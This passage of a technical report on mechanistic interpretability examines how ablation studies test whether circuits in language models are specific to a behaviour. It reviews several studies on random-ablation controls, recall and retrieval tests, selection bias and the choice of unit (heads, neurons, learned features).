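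Ablating circuit A lowered class A accuracy from 90 to 40 per cent, and lost recall could account for about 46 of those 50 points. This rough estimate assumes that the model can correct a factual mistake only if it can recall the fact. The ablation cut recall to 42/85 of its former level, or 49 per cent, so class A accuracy should fall to about 49 per cent of 90, which is 44. The two circuits still dissociate, but perhaps as circuits for facts and grammar.

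Random ablation doesn't expose the problem, because the loss on class A really is specific. The researcher has to measure recall separately.

### What counts as entanglement

The test in the recall column has no settled name. "Entanglement control" would be a natural name, but researchers also call such a test a knowledge probe, an off-target task or a specificity control, and those who study long prompts often call it a retrieval control. A literature search needs to include all of these names.

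"Entanglement" also has more than one meaning. Saldaña Ulloa used it for the similarity between two weight matrices. In this report, it still means damage outside the target class beyond what matched random ablations cause. In the invented case, ablating circuit A lowered recall by 43 points and ablating random parts lowered it by 2, so circuit A is entangled with recall, with an excess of 41 points.

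This definition of entanglement is based on damage, so two circuits can share many parts without being entangled. The damage is judged relative to random ablations, so a capability can lose most of its accuracy without being entangled if random ablations do just as much harm. A claim that a circuit is separate from recall therefore needs evidence that recall stays accurate when the circuit is ablated.

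### Six things to measure

"Knowledge" and "retrieval" cover several abilities, and an ablation can damage one while leaving the others alone. The main tests differ in what they can detect:

| Test | What a drop can reveal | What the test can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Open recall: "The capital of Australia is" | Loss of stored facts, or of access to them | Counts a differently worded answer as forgotten |
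| Multiple-choice knowledge | Loss of facts, or of the ability to compare options | Partial memory may be enough; losing the link between an answer and its letter looks like ignorance |
| True/false verification | Loss of facts, or of the ability to judge a claim | Half the answers are right by luck |
| In-context retrieval and copying | Loss of the ability to find and use information in the prompt | Exact copying can survive when finding information by its meaning fails |
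| Fluency, usually perplexity on ordinary text | General collapse | Few words in ordinary text depend on any one fact |
| Answer format: the share of outputs that are valid answers | Failure to respond in the required form | A valid answer can be wrong |

Open recall is the most direct test of stored facts. It gives the model no candidate answers to recognise, and guessing almost never succeeds. But scoring often checks only the first token, so a damaged model that begins "the city of" would score zero even if "Canberra" came next.

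Multiple-choice and true/false tests require judgment as well as recall, since the model has to pick the better answer or classify a claim as true or false. If the target behaviour is also a kind of judgment, an ablation that removes judgment should lower these scores even if it leaves every fact intact. Open recall tests avoid this problem because they don't require the model to compare answers or assess a claim.

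Guessing also makes raw drops hard to compare across tests. A fall from 80 to 50 per cent wipes out everything the model knew on a true/false test, but not on a test with four options. A simple correction gives the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

$$r = \frac{a' - g}{a - g},$$

where $a$ is accuracy before the ablation, $a'$ is accuracy after it, and $g$ is the accuracy from guessing. In both cases the fall is 30 points, but $r$ is 0 on the true/false test and 45 per cent on the four-option test.

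The experimenter can measure answer format by counting the valid answers in outputs she already has. Without that count, she can't tell whether a low score on any of the other tests reflects a loss of the ability being tested or a failure to give valid answers.

### A circuit for judging

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses these tests in the most detail. Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the grades can change with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

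Feldhus and colleagues proposed that a shared evaluator computes a judgment and that separate parts turn it into a number or a word. They studied five open models on five kinds of judgment: grammaticality, whether one sentence follows from another, similarity, the helpfulness of a response, and the sentiment of a review. For each kind, they traced one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for answers such as "Yes" or "No". They used a form of attribution patching that scores connections between parts, including those that cross from one token to another. The evaluator is the overlap between the two circuits.

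The rating circuits are good summaries of how the models rate. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the rating difference between a good input and a bad one.

There is also some evidence that the evaluator encodes a judgment. Feldhus and colleagues saved its activations on a prompt that received a top rating and copied them into a yes/no prompt about a bad input. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label in at least 99 per cent of cases on four tasks and 66 per cent on the fifth. But in the other four models, the rate was 50 per cent or lower in 17 of the 19 combinations tested. Quirke's arithmetic heads did not transfer in a similar test.

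#### Testing knowledge after the ablation

To test whether the evaluator also supports knowledge, they merged the evaluators for grammaticality, entailment and similarity, and zeroed every attention head and MLP block that sends information along the merged evaluator's connections. As a control, they zeroed equal numbers of heads and blocks from outside the evaluator, in three random draws. They counted the evaluator as entangled with a test only if ablating it reduced performance on that test more than the random control did.

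They used three subjects from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions; StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions require several facts; and CREAK, which has true and false claims about well-known things. For open recall, they had the models complete 300 statements from PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, and checked the first token of each completion. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after ablating the evaluator, with the mean accuracy after random ablation in brackets.

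| Model | Parts ablated | Clinical knowledge | Abstract algebra | Physics | StrategyQA | CREAK | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLP blocks | 78 → 48 (20.3) | 56 → 25 (20.7) | 53 → 38 (23.0) | 66.5 → 58.0 (47.2) | 81.5 → 84.0 (48.0) | 44.7 → 4.7 (3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLP blocks | 76 → 47 (22.3) | 35 → 29 (21.7) | 41 → 24 (21.0) | 67.0 → 61.5 (52.5) | 78.5 → 47.5 (48.7) | 62.7 → 5.7 (11.5) |
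| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLP blocks | 79 → 18 (55.7) | 47 → 22 (27.7) | 52 → 22 (28.0) | 65.0 → 62.5 (61.3) | 80.5 → 79.5 (76.8) | 60.3 → 49.7 (62.9) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLP blocks | 88 → 85 (63.0) | 59 → 57 (49.3) | 69 → 64 (56.0) | 71.5 → 71.5 (61.8) | 87.0 → 81.0 (74.8) | 62.3 → 54.0 (53.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLP blocks | 79 → 82 (80.0) | 47 → 47 (44.7) | 62 → 59 (56.7) | 50.5 → 52.5 (48.8) | 82.5 → 82.5 (81.0) | 59.3 → 46.3 (62.3) |
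| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | near 0 |

The clearest case of entanglement is clinical knowledge in Gemma-3-12B. Ablating the evaluator lowered accuracy from 79 to 18 per cent, about 38 points below the average of 55.7 per cent after random ablations. In algebra and physics the gap was only about 6 points, because random ablations alone brought both scores close to guessing. Feldhus and colleagues classify Gemma-3-12B as entangled and the other four models as modular, although they also report a smaller entanglement with recall in both Gemma models.

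#### When the random control is at chance

The rule could hardly have detected entanglement in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating the evaluator lowered clinical knowledge accuracy from 78 to 48 per cent, while ablating random parts lowered it to 20.3 per cent. The evaluator counts as not entangled under the rule because ablating it did less damage than the random control. But 20.3 per cent is no better than guessing, so ablating any circuit could not have done noticeably more damage than the control.

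The random ablations disabled nine whole MLP blocks and a head, which was enough to wreck the model, so the smaller drop in accuracy from ablating the evaluator is weak evidence that the model's knowledge was spared. Ablating the evaluator left 43 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy in clinical knowledge and none in algebra, where the score fell to exactly the chance level of 25.

The problem is clearest in open recall. Ablating the evaluator left Qwen2.5-7B with about a tenth of its recall, down from 44.7 to 4.7 per cent, yet the model counts as not entangled because random ablation left 3.4 per cent. Gemma-3-12B kept 82 per cent of its recall and counts as entangled. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that recall does not pass through the evaluator in the Qwen and Llama models, but the data cannot show this for the two smaller ones because their recall after random ablation is too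 low. In Llama-3.1-8B, recall was 5.7 per cent after ablating the evaluator and averaged 11.5 per cent after random ablation, though the random results varied by about 9 points.

Some results do show sparing. Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher on CREAK after the ablation than before it, and the two largest models, which lost only two or three MLP blocks, kept nearly all of their clinical knowledge. Gemma-3-27B's StrategyQA score isn't evidence for or against sparing, because the intact model already scored at about chance.

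There are also only three random sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. In Qwen2.5-14B, clinical knowledge scores averaged 63.0 after random ablation, with a standard deviation of 31.2, so the three sets must have done very different amounts of damage. Feldhus and colleagues drew the sets from anywhere outside the evaluator without matching layers, although they locate the evaluator mainly in the middle and late layers. If the random sets included more of the early MLP blocks, they would overstate generic damage and hide entanglement.

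A weaker ablation would be more informative. The experimenter could disable a smaller part of the evaluator and equally small random sets, or replace activations with averages instead of zeros, until accuracy stayed well above guessing when the random sets were ablated. The experiment could then detect either entanglement or sparing.

#### Recall and verification come apart

In Qwen2.5-7B, the same ablation left accuracy at 84 per cent on CREAK's true/false claims and 4.7 per cent on open recall. An experimenter would have reported that factual knowledge was unharmed after testing only true/false claims, or gone after testing only open recall. Recognising a true claim may require a weaker memory than producing the fact. The ablated model may also have begun its completions with some other word, which first-token scoring would count as forgetting. Counting valid answers would help to separate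 these explanations.

The results split differently in Gemma-3-12B, where Feldhus and colleagues zeroed the evaluator's three attention heads but not its MLP blocks. Accuracy fell from 79 to 63 per cent on clinical knowledge, from 47 to 29 on algebra and from 52 to 38 on physics, while zeroing three random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy on StrategyQA and CREAK barely changed, and open recall stayed at 60 per cent.

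These three heads are therefore unlikely to store or fetch facts. They are in layers 45 to 47, close to the output, and mainly carry information from the end of the instructions to the position where the model answers. Perhaps the model needs them to compare four options or to name the letter of the right one. Asking the same clinical questions without options would test this. Open recall fell to 49.7 only when the MLP blocks were also ablated, so the loss must come from those blocks, alone or in combination with the heads.

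Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of Gemma-3-12B's knowledge loss to the three heads. That fits algebra, where ablating the heads alone accounts for 18 of the 25 points lost, but not clinical knowledge, where it accounts for 16 of 61.

#### Two different ablations and one circuit

The evaluator is specific to judgment only if ablating it harms judgment more than knowledge. This row comparison requires measuring both under the same ablation, but Feldhus and colleagues used two different ones. They measured knowledge after zeroing whole heads and blocks. Their evidence that judgment collapses comes from replacing the evaluator's connections one after another with activations from prompts that deserved the opposite rating.

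These ablations are not comparable because zeroing a whole MLP block removes all of its computation, including computation unrelated to judging, while the substituted activations also supply evidence for the wrong rating, as in Senthil Kumar's subject–verb agreement task.

The gap matters most in the two largest models. Zeroing two or three MLP blocks left most of their knowledge intact, but it may also have left their judgment intact. Running the rating tasks after the same zeroing would show whether it did.

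Feldhus and colleagues also traced circuits for CREAK and StrategyQA, but they used them only to measure overlap with the evaluator and did not ablate them. The CREAK circuit included 71 to 92 per cent of the evaluator's parts in Gemma-3-12B and 36 to 64 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the cutoff and the number of prompts. Random sets would share about 5 per cent. Feldhus and colleagues take the higher overlap in Gemma-3-12B as further evidence that the model is entangled.

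Ablating the evaluator left CREAK accuracy almost unchanged in both models, even though the two circuits overlapped by 71 to 92 per cent. High overlap therefore did not predict damage here. The effect matrix is missing a row, which would come from ablating the CREAK circuit and measuring both claim verification and judgment. Without that row, the study shows at most a single dissociation.

### Heads that retrieve from the prompt

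None of these six tests targets in-context retrieval. But to rate the similarity of two sentences, a model has to carry information from both to its answer, so the effect of an ablation that blocked this transfer would look like a loss of judgment.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied the heads that do this kind of retrieval. Their main test was NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence in a long text and asks a question that shares few or no words with it. For example, the sentence might connect someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. The model has to connect the tower with the city, since looking for a repeated word doesn't help.

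Earlier methods look for heads that attend to the very word the model is about to write. Here, a useful head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" while raising the score of "Yuki". The method of Gema and colleagues, called LOCOS, therefore measures what each head writes. The contribution of position $j$ in the text to the right answer $y$ is

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j\,\mathbf{u}_y^{\top} W_O \mathbf{v}_j.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is how strongly the head attends to that position, $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the information it reads there, $W_O$ is the matrix that turns this information into the head's output, and $\mathbf{u}_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of $y$. The head's score is the total contribution from the relevant sentence minus the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the other text.

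#### The effect on retrieval

Gema and colleagues ablated the top-scoring heads in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the vector that each head uses to search the text with its average over 50 prompts, so the head still ran but could no longer adapt its search to the question. They scored the answers to 800 held-out prompts from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the right answer.

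In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402, and ablating 50 heads chosen by an earlier method lowered it to 0.292. Scores fell close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in the other, Qwen3-32B.

Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which contribute just as strongly to the right answer but from text outside the relevant sentence. This did no more harm than ablating random heads. The control addresses the objection that the result is circular because LOCOS picks heads that raise the right answer's score, so removing them must lower it.

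#### The effect on recall and arithmetic

They then tested three abilities that don't depend on information in the prompt: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 PopQA questions about very popular subjects, and adding or subtracting two numbers. Accuracy on all three stayed near baseline. The model could still answer questions and do arithmetic, so it had not collapsed, and its loss of retrieval is much easier to interpret than the loss in Bayram's passphrase experiment, which had no such controls.

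To compare methods, Gema and colleagues defined a dissociation score:

$$\text{DS}(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}.$$

$R_0$ and $P_0$ are the intact model's retrieval score and its mean accuracy on the three control tests, and $R(k)$ and $P(k)$ are the same measures after ablating $k$ heads. A combined score of 1 means that the model has lost all retrieval ability and kept its control abilities intact. LOCOS reached the highest peak combined score in every model.

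Because $P$ is an average, it can hide a serious loss on one control test. If the three control tests had equal baselines and accuracy on one fell to zero, $P$ would fall by only a third, and the score could still be 0.67. Readers therefore need to see each control accuracy separately. The peak score also comes from the number of heads that gives the most favourable result, so a fair estimate would need prompts that weren't used to choose that number.

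The control tests are also easy in two ways. The facts are very popular, so they probably have strong representations, which can weaken considerably before the top answer changes. The prompts are also short. "What is 47 + 23?" is a single line, whereas the NoLiMa prompts ran from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so the ablation might have damaged the handling of long prompts in general. Asking for the same facts and sums after several thousand tokens of irrelevant text would test this.

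These results are a single dissociation, because Gema and colleagues did not ablate a circuit for recall or arithmetic. The circuit they ablated was chosen for non-literal retrieval, but it affects more than that. Ablating it also damaged the copying of exact words from a long text in five of the six models, though less severely than it damaged non-literal retrieval.

#### Failures that look like failures of reasoning

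The same 50 heads also matter for tasks that are not retrieval tests. Ablating them in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on part of BABILong, where it must track an object as characters move it. Across six models and two benchmarks, ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05 in 11 of 12 cases.

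Ablating these heads impairs the model's ability to retrieve information from the prompt. Only a test of finding one stated fact in a long text would have revealed this. Without it, an experimenter who began with MuSiQue could easily have called the heads a circuit for multi-step reasoning, because intact recall and arithmetic rule out lost knowledge and general collapse but not a retrieval failure. Any behaviour class whose items contain information that the model must use needs such a test, with prompts of similar length.

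The choice of retrieval test also matters, because a single score can miss part of an ablation's effect. Ablating the heads chosen by the earlier, copying-based method lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating the LOCOS heads did in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, but it slightly raised BABILong accuracy in three models.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Copying can also hide damage. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models keep apart what is true in different contexts, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They wanted to change a model's stored colour and see whether its later conclusions changed too.

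Steele and colleagues' early designs failed because the prompt restated the colour close to the question. The model copied the restated colour instead of using the altered one, so its conclusion stayed the same. A researcher could have inferred that the conclusion did not depend on the stored colour. The restated word gave the model a second route to the answer, as backup heads do, but this one ran through the prompt. They fixed this by using prompts that do not repeat the colour near the question.

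If class B items contain their own answers, the model may still answer them correctly after circuit A is ablated only because it can copy those answers. Removing the answer from the prompt, or adding an equally prominent wrong one, shows whether the model was copying.

#### Reporting a value and reasoning with it

The improved design produced a result with the shape of a double dissociation. The prompt gave an object's colour and a sorting rule: blue and green things go to Anna, red and brown things to Ben. Steele and colleagues trained a small set of directions in the model's activations so that copying the part of an activation along those directions from another prompt would change the reported colour. They trained another set to change the person whom the model named. Then they measured how often each swap changed each answer:

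| Model | Directions trained on | Reported colour changed | Named person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the colour that the model reported never changed its conclusion. In Falcon3-3B, it changed the conclusion about half the time, so the reported colour and the conclusion were much less separate. Pythia-2.8b could not apply the sorting rule even when intact, so its results cannot be used to test whether the two are separate.

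This experiment uses swaps instead of ablations. A swap changes which colour or person the model names, but the model can still name one. The table therefore shows that an experimenter can control the two answers separately, but it doesn't show that the model needs different parts to produce them. Each result comes from a single training run. In a related test on Qwen, swapping along a random direction changed the answer 58 per cent of the time, so a random baseline for each cell would make figures such as 32 and 49 per cent easier to interpret.

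Timing could explain some of the separation. Steele and colleagues made their swaps in layer 34 of 36 in Qwen. If the model had already applied the sorting rule by then, changing the colour in layer 34 would come too late to affect the conclusion, even if the conclusion had depended on that colour earlier. In Falcon3 they made them in layer 13 of 22, and the conclusion often changed. The two models differ in other ways, but repeating the swaps at several layers in each would test this explanation.

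If the separation holds up, it limits what any recall test can show, because an ablated model might still recall a fact when asked but no longer use it in an answer, or the reverse.

### Scoring only the items whose fact survives

An obvious way to control for lost recall is to score the target class only on items whose fact the model can still retrieve after the ablation. If accuracy on those items is still low, lost recall can't be the whole explanation.

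*MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of scoring on intact models. Each prompt ended with an ambiguous sentence such as "Riley spilled the beans". A passage at the start, sometimes more than 100,000 tokens earlier, described either a warehouse full of beans or a team guarding a secret. The model had to say whether Riley had scattered beans or revealed the secret. Separate prompts tested whether the model could identify the opening passage and how it interpreted the sentence without it.

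The informative items are those that the model got wrong without the passage. On these, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the passage 98.9 per cent of the time but interpreted the sentence correctly in only 80.6 per cent of cases. Scoring only the items with successful retrieval raised interpretation accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so failed retrieval explained almost none of the errors. Several of the other seven models showed a smaller gap between retrieval and interpretation, or none.

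Because success in one prompt doesn't prove that the model also retrieved the passage in the other, He and colleagues asked both questions in the same prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified the passage every time, but gave the right interpretation in only 90 to 92 per cent of cases. The gap was smaller or absent in the two other models they tested this way.

#### The bias from choosing surviving items

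The facts a model still recalls after an ablation are not a random sample of those it recalled before. Suppose class A has 200 items, and the intact model corrects the mistake in 180 of them, or 90 per cent. With circuit A ablated, the model recalls the facts for only 84 items and corrects 76 of those. This is also about 90 per cent, so the ability to correct mistakes appears unharmed.

But the surviving facts are probably the best known, and the intact model may have corrected 82 of the same 84 items, or 98 per cent. The fair comparison is between 98 and 90 per cent, a drop of about 7 points before rounding. The experimenter always has to recalculate the baseline on the selected items.

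Recalculating the baseline doesn't remove all the bias. An ablation disrupts some items more than others, and the items whose recall survived tend to be those it disrupted least. Correction is more likely to have survived on these items too, so the measured drop in correction is probably too small. Applying the same selection after random ablations gives a reference point, although random ablations may leave different facts intact.

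A double dissociation has a similar problem. Ablating circuit B leaves nearly all the facts intact, but ablating circuit A leaves only 84. If each ablation were scored on the facts that survive it, the scores within a column would come from different items. The experimenter should use only items whose facts survive both ablations. He et al. had the same problem because each model had its own set of informative items, so they added a fixed set of hard items for comparisons between models.

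The experimenter can avoid selection by putting the missing fact in the prompt. If telling the model that Canberra is the capital of Australia raises accuracy on class A from 40 per cent to nearly 90, the ablation probably removed the facts and left the ability to correct mistakes intact. This works only if the model can still retrieve facts from the prompt after the ablation, so she has to measure that first. The model might also copy the only capital in the prompt. Adding another true fact, such as that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand, means the model has to select the one that corrects the mistake.

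## How the choice of unit changes the answer

Two behaviours can share parts of a model at one level of detail and not at another. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 MLP blocks with 9,216 neurons each. Suppose it adds numbers with 50 neurons in one block and chooses names with 50 other neurons in the same block. Disabling the whole block would make both behaviours fail, while disabling one group of neurons at a time would show a double dissociation. Both results would be correct, because the behaviours share a block but no neurons.

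Even single neurons can be too coarse a unit for separating two behaviours. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features, which researchers call superposition. Two behaviours may then share neurons but rely on different learned features. A researcher who calls a model modular therefore has to specify the units.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani measured how much the choice of unit matters. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The models did six tasks:

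- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)";
- indirect object identification;
- CopyColors, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object described in the prompt;
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions.

Li and Subramani scored every part of each model with two refinements of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap from a single gradient. The first, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points on the path between the altered prompt and the original, because one gradient can be close to zero even when the part matters. The second, RelP, changes the rules of the backward pass, for example by treating attention patterns as fixed. In the main results, they selected the top 10 per cent of parts for each prompt. A task's circuit contains the parts selected for at least half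 of its prompts.

They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of one prompt's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit. To measure whether the circuit matters, they compared it with a random set $R$ of the same size and composition. If $d(X,Y)$ is again the drop on task $Y$ from ablating circuit $X$, then

$$\text{necessity}(Y) = \frac{d(Y,Y) - d(R,Y)}{\text{acc}(Y)}.$$

If a model scores 90 per cent intact, 75 after a random ablation and 30 after ablating the task's own circuit, necessity is (60 − 15)/90 = 0.5. The specificity gap replaces the random set with the circuits for the other tasks. With $m$ tasks,

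$$\text{gap}(Y) = d(Y,Y) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{X \neq Y} d(X,Y).$$

A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit typically does as much harm as ablating the task's own. The results depended heavily on the unit:

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
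| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they include only a small fraction of the neurons the search selects for any one prompt. Li and Subramani found the same contrast when they repeated the ablations with average activations instead of zeros. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

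The averages hide a difference between models. Under RelP, the gap for heads and blocks was about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. The gap is also an average over the other circuits, so it can be large even when one of them affects a task nearly as much as the task's own circuit. For example, if ablating a task's own circuit lowers performance by 60 points, ablating each of four other circuits lowers it by 5, and ablating a fifth lowers it by 55, the gap is still 45 points. Showing a double dissociation between two particular behaviours therefore requires the individual cells of the effect matrix.

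The choice of partner prompts also limits what the ARC results can show about knowledge. For ARC and CopyColors, the partner prompt contains the same question with the answer options in a different order, so a different letter is correct. Because the model needs the same scientific fact for both ARC prompts, the search is more likely to select parts that connect an answer to its letter than parts that recall the fact.

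### Why circuits of heads and blocks look alike

A circuit containing ten per cent of Gemma 2 2B's 234 heads and MLP blocks has about 24 parts. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up 93.5 per cent of the average circuit in one Gemma model and 98.5 per cent in the other. A typical circuit thus contained about 22 of the 26 blocks, and any two such circuits must share at least 18. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Reuse is also high because a search that selects nearly every block for every prompt will select many of the same ones.

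The low specificity gap may partly be a floor effect. Zeroing 22 of 26 MLP blocks removes most of the model's computation, so accuracy may collapse on every task regardless of which four blocks remain. That would hide any difference between the circuits. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits. At 5 per cent, the gap was still close to zero in most cases, but those circuits contained 10 to 12 blocks in Gemma 2 2B. At 1 per cent, or at most three parts in the Gemma models, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Heads and blocks may therefore be better units than the main result suggests, at least for addition.

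The random control has a related problem. Li and Subramani say it is drawn from outside the circuit and has the same number of heads and blocks. But their EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks in every model and task, so too few blocks remain to build such a set. The control must have failed to match the circuit in some way, and the necessity of 0.56 is probably too high. RelP chose at most about half of the blocks in the Gemma models, which makes a proper match possible, and the mean necessity there was only 0.11 and 0.08. However, this may be because RelP selected less important parts. The problem does not affect the specificity gap, which does not use random sets.

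#### Ablating the shared and task-only parts

Two circuits that overlap heavily could still contain a few parts that make each one specific. To look for such parts, Li and Subramani used stricter circuits containing only the heads and blocks selected for every prompt. For each pair of circuits, they separately ablated the parts found in both, the parts found only in the first, and the parts found only in the second.

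Ablating the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the task-only parts generally harmed other tasks at least as much as their own. For Boolean logic, indirect object identification and CopyColors, ablating them also harmed their own task little more than ablating a random set did. Li and Subramani suggest that these parts are either noise from the scoring method or relevant to the task but not sufficient to support it.

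Addition was the exception, because ablating its task-only parts removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. This large single dissociation shows that a whole head or block can be fairly specific to a task. It is not a double dissociation, because none of the other five tasks had task-only parts whose ablation reduced accuracy on that task much more than on addition.

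In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to all six of the ordinary circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and three were attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to the tokens that matter for the task, placing 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in an addition prompt and 47 per cent on the names in an indirect object prompt. This head seems to do a general job that many tasks need. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 blocks, so it is unclear whether the tasks use the same neurons inside them.

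### Neurons and learned features

The neuron circuits pass the column comparison, but their cross-effects are sizeable. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26 to 31 per cent on average. This resembles a strong dissociation rather than a classical one, because accuracy on the other tasks also falls.

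Circuit size may explain some of the cross-effects. The ARC Challenge circuit in this model has about 170 neurons and the CopyColors circuit about 6,900, because the search selected the same neurons far more consistently on CopyColors. Ablating the larger circuit should do more generic damage, and the specificity gap doesn't correct for that.

Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on the task unchanged. The model does use neurons for this task, but few of them are reused across prompts, so a circuit built from recurring neurons can miss the ones that matter for a particular prompt.

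Li and Subramani found clearer evidence for this with learned features. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They tested only one of their five models, Gemma 2 2B, this way. Its indirect object circuit contained 256 features, and ablating them left accuracy at 100 per cent. When they instead ablated the top 10 per cent of features for each prompt, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name change from prompt to prompt.

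One might expect learned features to combine the consistency of whole components with the specificity of neurons. In this model they mostly behaved like neurons:

| Unit in Gemma 2 2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% across tasks | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Learned features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

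Feature circuits were more consistent than neuron circuits on five of the six tasks, but most of the improvement came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 per cent with neurons to 41 per cent with features. The feature circuits were also easier to inspect because they were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, with similar necessity. However, the autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, up to 53 per cent of the variance in one layer. Li and Subramani kept this remainder unchanged during the ablations, so any information in it survived.

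Low reuse is a serious problem for a double dissociation, which requires one fixed ablation for a whole behaviour class. If the relevant neurons change with the prompt, the behaviour may survive the ablation of its supposed circuit. The experimenter can avoid this by selecting neurons separately for each prompt, but she then selects them using the same prompt and right answer that she tests, which partly guarantees the damage. For a fair comparison, she would need to apply the same per-prompt selection to a second behaviour class. The 46-task study, which also works with neurons, has the same problem.

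None of the six tasks requires a long answer or multi-step reasoning, and the models have at most about four billion parameters. A larger model might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Circuit overlap as a measure

The Jaccard index, the usual measure of circuit overlap, depends heavily on the search method. Li and Subramani found an average overlap of 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. A researcher who compared circuits from different papers could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between behaviours.

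A difference in circuit size also limits the Jaccard index. Even if all 170 or so neurons in the ARC Challenge circuit also belonged to the CopyColors circuit of about 6,900, the index would be only 0.025. Li and Subramani report overlaps near zero for nearly every pair of neuron circuits, but some of those pairs could not have scored much higher.

The overlap looks different when compared with chance. On average, the ARC Challenge circuit in Gemma 2 2B shares 63 neurons with each of the other five circuits, while random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Much of this overlap is with the closely related ARC Easy circuit, but the overlap with the others is still far above chance. The chance level also depends on what the random sets are drawn from. Two random sets of 24 components from all of this model's heads and MLP blocks would share between two and three, whereas two random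 sets of 22 MLP blocks would share between 18 and 19. Most of the overlap between the model's whole-component circuits may therefore reflect the search's tendency to select MLP blocks.

The Jaccard index is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one behaviour depends on another without the reverse being true. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found this kind of one-way dependence in a network with about 58 million parameters that they trained to edit strings. They searched for neuron circuits for ten operations, including "copy", which outputs a string unchanged, and "repeat", which outputs it twice. They ran each circuit with all other neurons replaced by their averages. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90 per cent of the time, but the copy circuit never repeated one correctly.

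The size of such a difference depends partly on the scoring. Mondorf and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every symbol matched. The copying circuit scored zero on echo, but its predictions had an average similarity of 0.74 to the full model's, where 1 means identical. The two operations differ only at the end of the string, so the circuit could get most of each answer right and still fail every item. When one behaviour contains most of another, experimenters should also report a graded score.

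### Different symptoms from shared heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* gives a reason not to conclude that two sets of attention heads do separate jobs just because ablating one produces broken grammar and ablating the other produces fluent nonsense. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They searched for sets of heads whose ablation made the answer resemble the speech of people with aphasia, such as the halting speech of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but empty speech of Wernicke's.

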